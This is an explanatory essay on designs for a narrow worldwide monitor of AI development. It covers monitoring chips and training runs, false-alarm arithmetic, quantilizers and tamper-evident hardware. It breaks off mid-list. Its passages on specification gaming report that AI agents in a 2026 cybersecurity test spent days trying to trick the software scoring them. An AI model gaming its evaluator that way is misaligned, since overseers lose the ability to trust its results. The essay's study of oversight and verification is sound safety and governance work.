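# Alignment and security requirements for a narrow global monitor of AI development

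## What would a narrow global monitor of AI development be?

A narrow global monitor of AI development is a hypothetical worldwide system that would detect, and in some designs stop, prohibited work on artificial intelligence. The prohibited work is creating artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks, or superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses them at every cognitive task. The monitor is narrow because its own software would handle only a limited range of tasks, such as telling a large training run from ordinary use of a data centre. Every design involves an operator, the people or body running the monitor and receiving its reports, and a host, the state or company whose chips, data centres or staff the monitor covers. Nobody has built such a system, so evidence about it comes from published designs, their critics, and older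 systems of inspection and surveillance.

Advocates of worldwide monitoring believe that nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligent system safe, and that no country can keep one from appearing by holding back alone. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long warned of human extinction from AI, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. A joint American and Chinese pause with no enforcement elsewhere would probably last a couple of years before the next developer caught up. These are rough guesses based on the present gaps between models, and Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how far the current frontier is from superintelligence.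 But the argument for monitoring holds even if the estimates are well off. If a halt works only when everyone halts, and governments distrust one another, then each government needs some way to see what the others are doing.

A system with enough analytical power to monitor every AI laboratory on earth might itself be the kind of AI the monitor is meant to prevent. The suggested solution is to make the monitor narrow, so that it could stop others from building dangerous AI without its developers having to build such AI first.

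### From nanny to police

The original idea of a global AI monitor was broader. The philosopher David Chalmers had suggested that if no "Singularity" (a runaway growth of machine intelligence) arrives in the next few centuries, the most likely reason will be that humanity, or human-level AI, gives up trying to create one. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2012) described one way this could happen in *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity*. People would build an "AI Nanny" with mildly superhuman intelligence and surveillance powers to hold off the Singularity forever, or until humanity understood how to bring one about safely. Goertzel also had nanotechnology and synthetic biology in mind, since he expected people to want protection from them too. He conceded that the Nanny carried its own risks and, according to the wiki of LessWrong, a discussion forum on AI risk,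 thought it might be a necessary evil.

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon replied in the same year that building a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems involved in building a safe superintelligence. If they were right, building the Nanny first would save no time, because anyone who could build it safely could also build a superintelligence safely.

Alexey Turchin accepted the objection and changed the design. In *Narrow AI Nanny* (2018), he framed the problem as a contradiction, in which AGI must exist because only something that powerful could police the world, and must not exist because it could not be controlled. He listed three ways to make an AI that only half exists: removing its agency, so that it merely extends human minds; removing the "artificial" part, by copying human brains into computers; or removing its generality. He chose the third. A narrow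 Nanny would get its strength from "access to large amounts of data and other resources" and would need little intelligence in the ordinary sense. His best historical example is the bombe, the electromechanical machine with which Alan Turing and his colleagues broke the German Enigma cipher. It gave the Allies an enormous advantage in information and had no goals of its own to worry about.

The wartime codebreaking example supports the case for a narrow monitor less than it seems to, because the codebreakers knew exactly what success looked like. A correct decryption produces readable German. A monitor would have to recognise research that nobody has yet done, from indirect signs, among a great deal of permitted work that resembles it. Whether narrow software can do this is an empirical question that the example does not settle.

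"Narrow" can also describe either a monitor's abilities or its mandate, and the literature tends not to distinguish the two. Turchin's system would have narrow abilities but a broad mandate. It would watch for biological and nuclear risks as well as unauthorised AI, and would do everything that intelligence agencies do now, with no blind spots.

### Four parts and three designs

A monitor can do up to four jobs. It can collect data about chips, buildings or people, judge whether the data show a prohibited activity, decide how to respond, and enforce that decision. Different people or systems can do each job. A monitor that does all four is closer to a police force than to an alarm, which does only the first two.

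Turchin's "AI Police" would perform all four functions. To collect information, it would identify all researchers and research centres that might be capable of dangerous work and install instruments in every such centre. Software would judge that information by looking for early signs of danger. Turchin models this on the "predictive policing" tried in New Orleans, where software from the data-analysis company Palantir used social-network activity to pick out potential criminals for closer watching. Decision and enforcement would fall to a nuclear superpower that, probably through an intelligence agency, had gained a decisive advantage in narrow AI, knew that it had it, and used it to take over the world. After setting up the AI Police, the superpower would ban advanced AI research or let it proceed slowly along some safe path.

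Turchin does not recommend this plan, which he calls possibly "both dangerous and immoral". He would much prefer a United Nations committee for the prevention of global risks, but he considers one unlikely and thinks it would need the AI Police anyway. His design is the least specified of the three. He gives no threshold between permitted and prohibited research and no estimate of the false-alarm rate, the share of permitted activities that the monitor would wrongly flag. A laboratory suspected by mistake would have no procedure for clearing itself.

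The other two designs start by monitoring hardware. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and come from a handful of manufacturers. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists monitoring computing power among the most promising ways to verify what developers do. The first reason it gives is that frontier AI requires computing power.

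MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025 turns this into rules. It measures training in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations that a training run performs. Scher and colleagues would prohibit runs above a strict threshold, for which they suggest 10²⁴ FLOP, and would require approval and monitoring for runs between that and 10²² FLOP. Smaller runs would be free. To make the rules stick, a coalition under American and Chinese leadership would locate existing chips through customer and supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, power consumption, intelligence work, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. It would also track every new chip and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored sites. (The H100 is a widely used AI chip from Nvidia; 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.)

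An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training, so 16 of them perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. At that rate they would reach 10²² FLOP in a week and 10²⁴ FLOP in roughly two years. The limit on unmonitored chips therefore helps enforce the strict threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP fairly well, but it helps much less with the lower threshold of 10²² FLOP, where the coalition would have to rely on reporting and its other sources.

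Humans would make most of the judgements in this scheme. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips until engineers developed tamper-resistant mechanisms inside them that could tell training from everyday use. Because better algorithms can make a small training run as powerful as a large one, the coalition would also restrict research. It would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers, and inspectors who confirm that approved runs use only approved methods. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would make the decisions. Enforcement would start with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans, and could escalate to disrupting a project. Little of this depends on AI, so the draft is narrow mainly in its mandate,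 which explicitly exempts things like self-driving cars.

The third design would let AI development continue. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040*, a scenario subtitled *Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow down and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of around 2030. The group recommends the plan but says it does not expect it to happen. According to *Executive summary*, by the blogger hardlyworking1, the plan begins with a temporary pause in AI capabilities research and a public declaration by each country of its computing power.

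Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains how Plan A would work in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones, and move them all into licensed data centres, or "whitesites", where each side's auditors could inspect the other's machines. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would account for 98.5% of existing chips, and that a country training a military AI on the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The two governments would together raise a common ceiling on AI capabilities, and other countries would take part but have little real say.

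The project has an unusual enforcement mechanism, which it calls "mutually assured compute destruction". Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* describes an arrangement in which the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, and American chips would run only while they kept receiving encrypted "continue" messages from China. Either power could therefore stop the chips alone. The arrangement addresses a danger created by slowing progress, since potential for a sudden leap builds up during the slowdown and a broken deal could release it all at once.

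It is unclear how well this would work. The 98.5% figure and the decade of safety come from Plan A itself, and Alexander writes that the monitoring technology would take another one to two years to get ready. Plan A also stops being narrow in its later stages. By the mid-2030s, it has AIs at the level of the most gifted humans, checked mainly by other AIs that different companies and countries have built and that report anything suspicious to human staff. These monitoring AIs would be general systems, so Muehlhauser and Salamon's worry fully applies to them.

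Chip-based designs also become less effective over time. Scher and colleagues say that new development methods would weaken their agreement, and Alexander concedes that once academic-grade hardware can train a dangerous AI, a deal between mutually distrustful parties becomes impossible. MIRI's draft would suppress the research that could make such training possible. Plan A would instead publish all AI research and slow algorithmic progress by other means. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post thought this approach was far too weak, given how much past progress has come from researchers freely sharing ideas. As tracking chips becomes a less reliable way to tell what people are building, a monitor has to learn more about the people themselves, which makes it more like Turchin's police.

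### Five ways to fail

Five parties could make a monitor fail, and each calls for a different safeguard. The host has the most obvious motive. It owns the site and employs the staff, and if it wanted to cheat, it would try to keep chips out of the count or give the monitor false information. To guard against this, a monitor needs tamper resistance, which makes interference hard, and tamper evidence, which makes it detectable.

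An outside intruder might want the secrets that pass through the monitor, or control of its power to halt other people's computers. The same two properties therefore apply to the operator's own equipment. Access for monitoring can conflict with protection from intruders. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* (August 2026), Naci Cankaya, who works on verification technology, reports from a workshop on devices that copy data-centre traffic for inspection. Participants found that the devices might conflict with the encrypted-traffic requirements of Security Level 5, a grade of protection intended to hold off the most capable states.

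The operator is harder to guard against because it has legitimate access. It could ignore an alarm about a friend, invent one about a rival, or gradually let the system be used for other purposes. Turchin worries about officials with "personal egoistic goals", and about a blind spot at the centre of any over-centralised system. Guarding against the operator therefore requires auditability, which means that other parties can check what the monitor is, what it does and what it has done.

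A state could use the monitor for its own ends by dominating the body that runs it. In Turchin's plan, such control is part of the design, since a single superpower owns the system from the start. Other proposals require the monitor to resist this kind of capture, usually through threshold approval, a rule that an action needs the consent of at least *k* of *n* separate parties.

The system itself might also pursue its task in ways that nobody intended. It needs bounded goals, and it needs to be corrigible in case the bounds are wrong. A corrigible system accepts correction and shutdown by its rightful overseers without resisting or manipulating them.

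### The position in December 2026

None of the three designs has been built. Cankaya's workshop was still working out roadmaps for small demonstrations with off-the-shelf parts. Cankaya reviewed *If you can't trust then verify*, a post from the same month, which includes at his request a reminder that the scheme is a proposal and that many pieces need extensive work.

Diplomacy has advanced, but mostly on communication. On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. The proposal did not cover controls on chip exports, according to Stanciuc (2026), *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Later that week, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a safety channel, according to CBS News (2026), *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. By mid-November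 the alert system was still not operating, and VOA (2026), citing Reuters, reported that senior officials were communicating largely through direct contact.

Bessent had said that the two sides would use the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen to work out how to warn each other about safety problems and share methods for testing advanced systems. After the leaders met there on 19 November, Trump announced that they would establish "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of their content, timing or application. HuffPost Greece, citing Reuters, reported that Trump had told NBC that he and Xi agreed on safeguards at least on a minimal basis, but when asked what that meant, he said they had not gone into definitions.

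The most specific result concerned weapons. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that this commitment appeared in no written statement from the talks. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) carried an account from the Chinese news agency Xinhua in which Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control.

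None of these accounts mentions inspections, a register of chips or any other way for either side to verify the other's claims. An alert system works only if the government that had the accident chooses to report it, and a monitor is meant to remove that dependence. Trump also declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of AI at the summit. Plan A would have the two governments share control of the chip supply. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, however, reported that on 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad.

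## Why does a narrow monitor still need bounded goals?

Turchin made his AI Nanny narrow to escape Muehlhauser and Salamon's objection, which applied to a Nanny with general intelligence. *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) says Goertzel wanted his Nanny to have intelligence, surveillance, control of a massive contingent of robots and an explicit set of goals. Turchin's narrow version gives up the general intelligence but keeps global surveillance, a means of enforcement and a goal, so it could still do a lot of damage.

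Removing general intelligence from a monitor removes only some of its dangers. According to *FAI-complete*, a LessWrong entry, even a "tool" AI could be as hard to make safe as a Friendly AI, an older name for a superintelligence that reliably benefits people. The tool would have to decide how many resources to use and how to make its answers accurate and understandable, and it could get those decisions catastrophically wrong. This is a reasonable worry about a tool with general intelligence. It has little force against software that takes a data centre's power readings and returns a number between 0 and 1, because the developers have already settled how much hardware it uses and what its answers look like. So I think Turchin's reply to the original objection succeeds.

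### What narrowness removes

Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns long-range planning. A system that pursues a goal over months has a reason to keep itself running and gather resources, since both make almost any goal easier to reach. A classifier, which is software that sorts inputs into categories, has no such reason. It takes data about each computing job and returns a score for how likely the job is to be prohibited. It doesn't represent what happens after that, so it has no plans that anyone could obstruct.

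A classifier also cannot improve itself, because its parameters stay fixed until its developers release a new version. Turchin and colleagues propose building a larger Nanny from many opaque neural networks, so that it could not easily redesign itself, and making it too big to leak onto the internet. Opacity seems a poor way to make a monitor safe, since it would also stop outsiders from understanding what they were checking.

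These benefits come from narrow abilities, not from a narrow mandate. A program that can only classify power readings will never do anything else, but a general language model told to look for illegal training runs keeps all its other abilities. For example, agents that OpenAI had assigned to a cybersecurity test spent days trying to trick the software that scored them. This happened during the July 2026 hacking incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarizes an inquiry by the research groups METR and Redwood Research.

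One way to tell the two kinds of system apart is to ask what the monitor could do if somebody deleted its instructions. Turchin and colleagues describe four levels of Nanny, and the simplest, a distributed surveillance system with little intelligence, passes this test easily. The higher levels, in order, are an AI that relies on extensive knowledge instead of quick reasoning, a network of narrow AIs acting as police, and Goertzel's superintelligence. The network is the hardest to judge because its parts, even if each can do only one thing, may together be able to do something that nobody tested.

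### What narrowness leaves

A narrow monitor can still have the wrong target. An agreement like MIRI's aims to prevent dangerous AI, but the monitor has to look for something measurable, such as the number of operations in a training run. AI researchers call it "specification gaming" when a system scores well on its stated objective in a way its designers did not want. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives the example of a program that learned to circle one spot in a boat-racing game, hitting the same boost repeatedly and never finishing the race.

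A classifier can go wrong in a similar way during training. Suppose most of the known examples of prohibited runs come from one country, whose data centres use an unusual cooling system. Training might then produce a classifier that detects the cooling system. It would do very well in tests on similar examples, but in use it would flag that country's law-abiding companies and miss violations elsewhere. This can happen even if the software is not intelligent and does no long-range planning.

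Conditions will also change after the developers finish testing. New chips will have different power profiles, new training methods will leave different traces, and some of the change will be deliberate. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of AI agents, discusses Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once people optimise for it. The adversarial version is hard to observe early because adversaries won't want to manipulate the measure until testing is over. Here the adversaries are the hosts, who may have very capable staff and software, and making the monitor less intelligent does not limit how hard they work against it. A trial in which every host behaves well is therefore weak evidence that the monitor will work later.

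A monitor's rewards can also cause trouble. Suppose developers train a classifier by giving it one point for every violation it reports and taking away *w* points for every false alarm. If a job has probability *p* of being prohibited, reporting it earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*w* points on average, so the best strategy is to report every job for which *p* is greater than *w*/(1 + *w*). If *w* is zero, the classifier should report everything. If *w* is 0.01, it should report any job with more than about a 1% chance of being prohibited, and if *w* is 9, only jobs with more than a 90% chance. The choice of *w* determines how many innocent hosts the parties will accuse to catch one guilty host, so it is a political decision, though a programmer could easily make it by accident.

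The same thing can happen to the people involved. Even if the engineers had chosen *w* well, an operator whose budget grew with the number of reported violations would have a reason to prefer a low *w*.

Turchin's model of predictive policing has another problem when the monitor is trained on the results of its own use. If inspectors visit only the sites that the monitor flags, and developers train the next version on what the inspectors find, the monitor will tend to confirm its earlier predictions because nobody has collected evidence about the other sites. The operator could reduce this problem by sending some inspectors to randomly chosen sites.

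### How many alarms would be false?

Even an accurate monitor would raise mostly false alarms if violations were rare. Suppose that the monitored data centres run 1,000,000 large jobs a year, 10 of which are prohibited, and that the monitor detects 99% of prohibited jobs and wrongly flags 0.1% of permitted ones. It would then raise about 10 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so about 99% of its alarms would be false.

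A second check can remove nearly all the false alarms if it is independent of the first. Suppose that inspectors use a different kind of evidence, such as a host's staffing records, and make errors at the same rates. They will wrongly confirm only 0.1% of the 1,000 false alarms, or about one a year. The two checks together will still catch about 98% of the prohibited jobs.

| Illustrative case | False alarms a year | True alarms a year | Share of alarms that are true |
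|---|---|---|---|
| One check, 10 prohibited jobs | 1,000 | 9.9 | 1% |
| Two independent checks, 10 prohibited jobs | 1 | 9.8 | 91% |
| Two independent checks, 1 prohibited job | 1 | 0.98 | About half |
| Two checks that share a tenth of their false alarms, 10 prohibited jobs | 101 | 9.8 | 9% |

The bottom two rows show how fragile the 91% figure is. If the agreement deters nearly everyone, true alarms become rarer while false ones continue at the same rate, so each alarm is less likely to be true. And if an odd but legal kind of job sets off both checks, most of the benefit of the second check disappears. Two classifiers that the same team trained on the same data could easily share a tenth of their mistakes.

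On these numbers, automatic enforcement can't rely on a single check, because shutting down every flagged job would stop nearly three permitted jobs a day. With two independent checks, it would stop about one a year, and the chance of at least one wrongful shutdown within five years would be over 99%. Whether that is tolerable depends on what a shutdown involves. Stopping a company's job for an afternoon is a nuisance, but in Plan A, where either power could halt the chips, stopping the wrong data centres could look like an attack.

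The same monitor looks much better as an alarm for human inspectors. A thousand alarms a year is about 20 a week, which a modest staff could investigate.

### Ways to bound the monitor

The most important limit is to separate detection from enforcement, so that the software that raises an alarm cannot also act on it. Nuclear inspection already works roughly this way. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets safety protocols, demands openness and conducts inspections. Turchin and colleagues point out that when the agency fails, other countries have to respond with sanctions, as with Iran and North Korea, or military intervention, as in Iraq.

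Turchin and colleagues doubt that this arrangement would be quick enough for AI. They argue that a United Nations agency would need much tighter and faster control, including the power to use force and possibly cyber or nuclear weapons. It would then amount to a world government for containing AI, and they expect little or no support for one unless a spectacular accident happens first.

The concern about speed is reasonable. At 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would need at least 12 days to reach MIRI's strict threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP. A cluster of 10,000 would need only 28 hours. A committee that met once a month would be too late in both cases.

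The monitor can respond quickly without acting drastically. The parties could let it pause a suspicious job for an hour, after which the job would resume unless a human inspector renewed the pause. In the illustrative example, a thousand false alarms a year would then cause about a thousand hours of paused work, spread over a million jobs. The parties would leave sanctions, longer shutdowns and any use of force for people to decide after a second check. In general, software should do less on its own when an action is harder to reverse.

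Iraq also shows a limit of separating detection from enforcement. In March 2003, the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme, and an American-led coalition invaded anyway. Separation prevents a faulty detector from starting a war by itself, but the enforcers can still ignore its findings.

A second kind of bound is a fixed list of observable violations, such as more than 16 H100s at an unregistered site or a run above 10²⁴ FLOP without approval. Inspectors could confirm each violation, and a host could dispute it with evidence. Turchin's AI Police would instead look for signs of danger, which are hard to define in advance, so a host could not know whether it was complying. A list will miss dangerous work that its drafters did not foresee, so the parties would have to revise it regularly. That is slower than letting software learn new patterns, but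 governments would decide what to prohibit.

The parties should also limit what data the monitor receives and what it can do. A system that counts chips does not need to read employees' messages. Its output could be limited to the site, the item on the list and the supporting measurements. If the software cannot send anything else, even a badly trained version can do harm only by reporting too much or too little. A system with access to the hosts' machines could fail in many more ways.

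Finally, the monitor should not be able to widen its own remit by adding sensors, changing its thresholds, retraining itself or extending its list. Those changes should need approval from the parties to the agreement, and an expiry date would stop old permissions from lasting by default. This rule guards against software expanding its remit because doing so helps it meet its objective. It does less against function creep, where people gradually use a system for purposes beyond the one they approved.

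### Quantilizers and the cost of optimising less

Some parts of a monitor will have to choose between actions, and they can't do that from a list of violations alone. An operator with 1,000 alarms and 50 inspectors has to decide where to send the inspectors, and software might do this by picking the plan that scores best on some measure of expected violations found. But if the measure is imperfect, the best-scoring plan may be one nobody would want.

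In 2016 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed an alternative called a quantilizer. It starts with a baseline probability distribution over actions, which might describe what human inspectors would ordinarily do. It ranks those actions by expected score, keeps the top fraction *q*, and chooses randomly among them in proportion to their baseline probabilities. At *q* = 0.1, it picks from the highest-scoring tenth of ordinary human decisions. At *q* = 1, it imitates the inspectors, and as *q* approaches zero, it becomes an ordinary optimiser restricted to actions that inspectors might take.

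The advantage is a guarantee about costs that nobody has measured. Suppose that each action *a* has an unknown cost *C*(*a*), which is never negative. If the baseline takes the action with probability *D*(*a*), a quantilizer takes it with probability *Q*(*a*), which is at most *D*(*a*)/*q*, because discarding the other actions makes the remaining ones at most 1/*q* times as likely. Multiplying by the costs and adding up gives:

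expected cost of the quantilizer = Σ *Q*(*a*)*C*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) × Σ *D*(*a*)*C*(*a*) = (1/*q*) × expected cost of the baseline

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a 0.1-quantilizer has at most 10 times the expected harm of its baseline, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. If ordinary inspection decisions cause a diplomatic incident once in 10,000 times, a 0.1-quantilizer with those decisions as its baseline would cause one at most once in 1,000 times. According to *When to use quantilization*, a LessWrong post, no other strategy can get a higher score under the same limit on how much more likely any action may become than in the baseline.

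The bound also supports the rule about the monitor's remit. If human inspectors never give the monitor new sensors, the baseline probability of that action is zero. Dividing zero by *q* still gives zero, so the monitor would never add sensors either. *Embedded Agency* compares the approach to choosing from a large heap of apples that includes one rotten apple. A random choice is probably safe, but a very determined search for some special apple might find the rotten one.

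Quantilizers would help only some parts of a monitor, however. A classifier does not need one, because it only scores each job. An inspection scheduler might benefit from one if there is a trusted baseline. *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where trusted distributions come from, and the answer is unclear for a monitor that has never existed. The operator could borrow a baseline from nuclear inspection, but the work is different. If the baseline includes corrupt decisions, a 0.1-quantilizer could make them up to 10 times as often.

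Repetition weakens the guarantee further. If a quantilizer with *q* equal to 0.1 makes 10 decisions in a row, a particular sequence of 10 actions can become 10¹⁰ times as likely as it was under the baseline. This matters when the harm comes from the combination of actions, such as 10 individually normal inspections that together amount to harassment of one country. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, a post on the Alignment Forum, extends the idea to sequences of decisions, but it relies on an assumption about the independence of costs that this kind of harassment would probably violate.

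Carey splits an action's true value into the score and a hidden part that the score leaves out. If the hidden part of the baseline's actions averages no worse than −*k*, and no action has a hidden benefit greater than *b*, then the quantilizer's true value is at least its expected score minus *k*/*q* minus *b*(1 − *q*)/*q*. With *q* equal to 0.1, that means subtracting 10*k* and 9*b*. The limit on hidden benefits is needed because large benefits from some actions can offset, in the baseline's average, large harms from the actions the quantilizer selects. If hidden benefits or harms have no limit, a quantilizer has no guarantee, and imitating the baseline is the only strategy that does.

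For a monitor, *b* could be very large. An ordinary visit that exposed a secret superintelligence project would be worth far more than any score it received. The guarantee is therefore most useful for routine choices, such as which of several similar sites to visit first, and least useful for the rare decisions on which the whole agreement depends. The parties would do better to rely on people for those decisions.

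Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks: driving a car up a hill, making a robot hop, and playing video pinball. In all three, they did better on the true objective than a system that maximised the flawed one. In the robot task, for example, the maximiser had learned to lean forward and fall over. A 0.01-quantilizer also did much better at hopping than simple imitation of human players, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including pinball, the only one to which the theoretical guarantee applied. These experiments are small, but they suggest that a monitor should try imitating good inspectors first.

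*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that limiting how strongly an AI optimises would reduce performance too much to be a worthwhile safeguard. That conclusion concerns general AI systems, whose developers want as much capability as they can get. A monitor's inspection scheduler can be slightly worse than the best possible one, especially since random choices also make inspections harder for hosts to predict. The paper is more positive about "myopic" training, which gives a system no reward for outcomes beyond a short time horizon. It cites work by Farquhar and colleagues (2025) in which myopic training combined with human approval of each step avoided reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in a reward, over several steps. For an inspection scheduler, experienced inspectors would judge whether each recommendation made sense when the software made it, and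 the software would not be rewarded for the number of violations found by the end of the year. A yearly reward might teach it to ignore small violations until they grew into more serious ones.

### Will evaders force the monitor to become general?

The best objection is that a narrow monitor may not stay narrow. As evaders find better ways to train AI, the monitor must recognise subtler violations, and eventually only a general AI will be able to do it. Muehlhauser and Salamon's argument would then apply again.

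Improvements in algorithms may put pressure on a narrow monitor to become more general. Suppose the computation needed for a given capability halves each year. A model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² FLOP in under seven years, and the 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues would let anybody keep could train it in a week. If algorithms improved threefold each year, this would take just over four years. The parties could respond by lowering their thresholds, but the monitor would then have to examine many more jobs. Suppose it uses two successive checks, each of which wrongly flags 0.1% of the jobs it examines. If the number of jobs rose from 1 million to 100 million a year, the first check would produce 100,000 false alarms, and 100 would remain after the second, up from one. To get back to one, the false-alarm rate of each check would have to fall to 0.01%. The obvious way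 to achieve this is to learn more about each job by reading its code and the research behind it, which general models are good at.

Commercial habits also favor tools that act on their own. The writer Gwern has argued that such tools are more efficient. Turchin and colleagues infer from this that even a collection of narrow AI services could become or produce dangerous agents.

I still don't think the objection is decisive. As long as dangerous training needs thousands of chips, most of the monitor's work is tracking physical hardware. Better algorithms don't make a warehouse full of chips easier to hide, and a program can count chips without understanding what they compute. MIRI's restrictions on research would help too, although relying on them is somewhat circular, because they work only if the monitor, or the people it assists, can detect the research. But even restrictions that miss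 some research would buy time.

The parties could also hire more inspectors. If each alarm takes one inspector two days, the original 1,010 alarms a year would need about nine full-time inspectors, and a hundred thousand would need about 900. That is roughly the staff of a small government agency, which would be cheap for an agreement meant to prevent human extinction. People can supply the general judgement that the monitor lacks, so the software only has to reduce a hundred million cases to a number that people can handle. This stops working if each case becomes too technical for an ordinary inspector, or if the prohibited work moves onto computers too common to list, and nobody knows when either will happen.

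Operators will probably want to use general models long before the narrow tools stop working, because general models are convenient. A general model that summarises documents for an inspector, with no power to stop anything, is much less dangerous than one that controls chips, but the inspector still has to trust the summary. The parties to the agreement should decide whether to accept that risk, and they could settle in advance what will happen when the narrow tools stop working. If an operator could replace a classifier with a general model in a routine software update, the monitor's remit would widen without anyone having agreed to it.

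## How could it resist tampering?

Narrow software and a clear list of violations are useful only if the measurements behind them are accurate. The monitor would have to protect outsiders from the hosts, but its sensors would sit in buildings the hosts own, on equipment the hosts' engineers maintain. Some hosts would be states that design their own chips, employ professional codebreakers and could spend years studying any device installed on their territory.

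Nobody can promise that such equipment will resist all tampering. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) reviewed the public research on sealed enclosures for chips and concluded that the best ones are very hard to defeat, but that a state could probably do it. A more realistic goal is for tampering to leave a trace that the operator finds within a stated time, before the host has gained much.

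### How quickly, and how many checks?

How quickly an operator must detect interference depends on how many chips the host could divert. An operator that always found interference within a week could stop a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s before the cluster reached MIRI's strict threshold, but not a cluster of 10,000, which could reach it in little more than a day.

Random inspection works well for the smaller cluster. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, each in its own sealed enclosure, and the host secretly opens 1,000 of them. Each random check has a 1% chance of picking an opened enclosure, so the chance of finding at least one in *n* checks is about 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which passes 95% at roughly 300 checks. If a broken seal shows only half the time, inspectors need about 600. Mediocre seals can therefore still work, because inspectors need to catch only one opened enclosure. Petrie and Aarne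 make a similar point about Cold War seals. People have apparently learned to defeat some of them, but doing that to a large share of a data centre's chips without anyone noticing would be much harder.

If the host opened 10,000 enclosures, 29 checks would be enough, but inspectors would have to make them every day. Petrie and Aarne suggest using cameras and a frequent "all OK" signal from each chip between visits. The operator would investigate any chip that failed to send the signal.

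The arithmetic assumes that the host sometimes fails to defeat the seal. If it had a method that always worked, no number of checks would help. The parties therefore need more than one kind of seal, and they should send some seals to a laboratory for closer examination.

### Six layers of evidence

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give the most complete list of defences in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND that had not been formally peer reviewed. They drew on published work and 18 expert interviews. They consider a state determined to hide the use of thousands of chips over several months, and propose six layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself.

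| Layer | How it works | What remains to be built or settled |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | The chip runs only approved system software and signs records of its work | More secure chip designs that manufacturers adopt, and a way to recognise disguised work |
| Network taps | Separate devices copy samples of the data passing between chips | Suitable taps, and a way to check the samples against the declared work |
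| Analogue sensors | Devices measure physical quantities such as power, and trusted computers repeat parts of the declared work | Good estimates of the power each job should use, tests for faked records, and sealed server enclosures |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations through protected channels | No new technology, but nobody knows how many would report |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | No new technology, but some staff may lie well |
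| National intelligence | States spy on one another, as they do already | Little, though other countries may find the results hard to check |

Security features inside the chip offer the best view of what it is doing, but the chip would then report on its own work. Researchers have repeatedly defeated the hardware security of leading companies, sometimes on small budgets. Baker and colleagues' interviewees said that chip companies are reluctant to give up speed for security and rarely ask leading outside laboratories to test their products. Manufacturers usually cannot fix a hardware flaw after making the chip. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

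*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that confidential computing, the protected mode in which an AI chip can prove what software it is running, does not yet work for jobs spread over several chips. Training a leading model takes hundreds or thousands of chips.

Separate devices avoid many of these difficulties. The parties could design them together, keep them simple, publish the plans and attach them to existing chips. But the devices have to infer from outside what a chip is doing, so their estimates are less precise. The parties might also need enormous numbers of them, because the most precise version of the scheme puts a sensor or tap on every chip, and Nvidia shipped an estimated 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. One device per rack would be cheaper but would leave more computing unexplained. Baker and colleagues therefore think external devices suit the early years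 of an agreement, before better algorithms make a small amount of unexplained computing dangerous.

Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every problem they identified, but they expect that hosts could get around all three technical layers until engineers make substantial progress.

### A sealed chip, step by step

The most developed chip-level design is the "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee", or flexHEG, described by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. It would work as follows:

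1. Engineers place an AI chip and its memory in a sealed enclosure, together with a small "guarantee processor". The processor sits between the chip and the outside world, so all data and instructions pass through it.
2. While the chip works, the processor collects facts about the job, such as the number of operations. Processors in different enclosures exchange encrypted messages and add up their counts, because a training run may cover thousands of chips.
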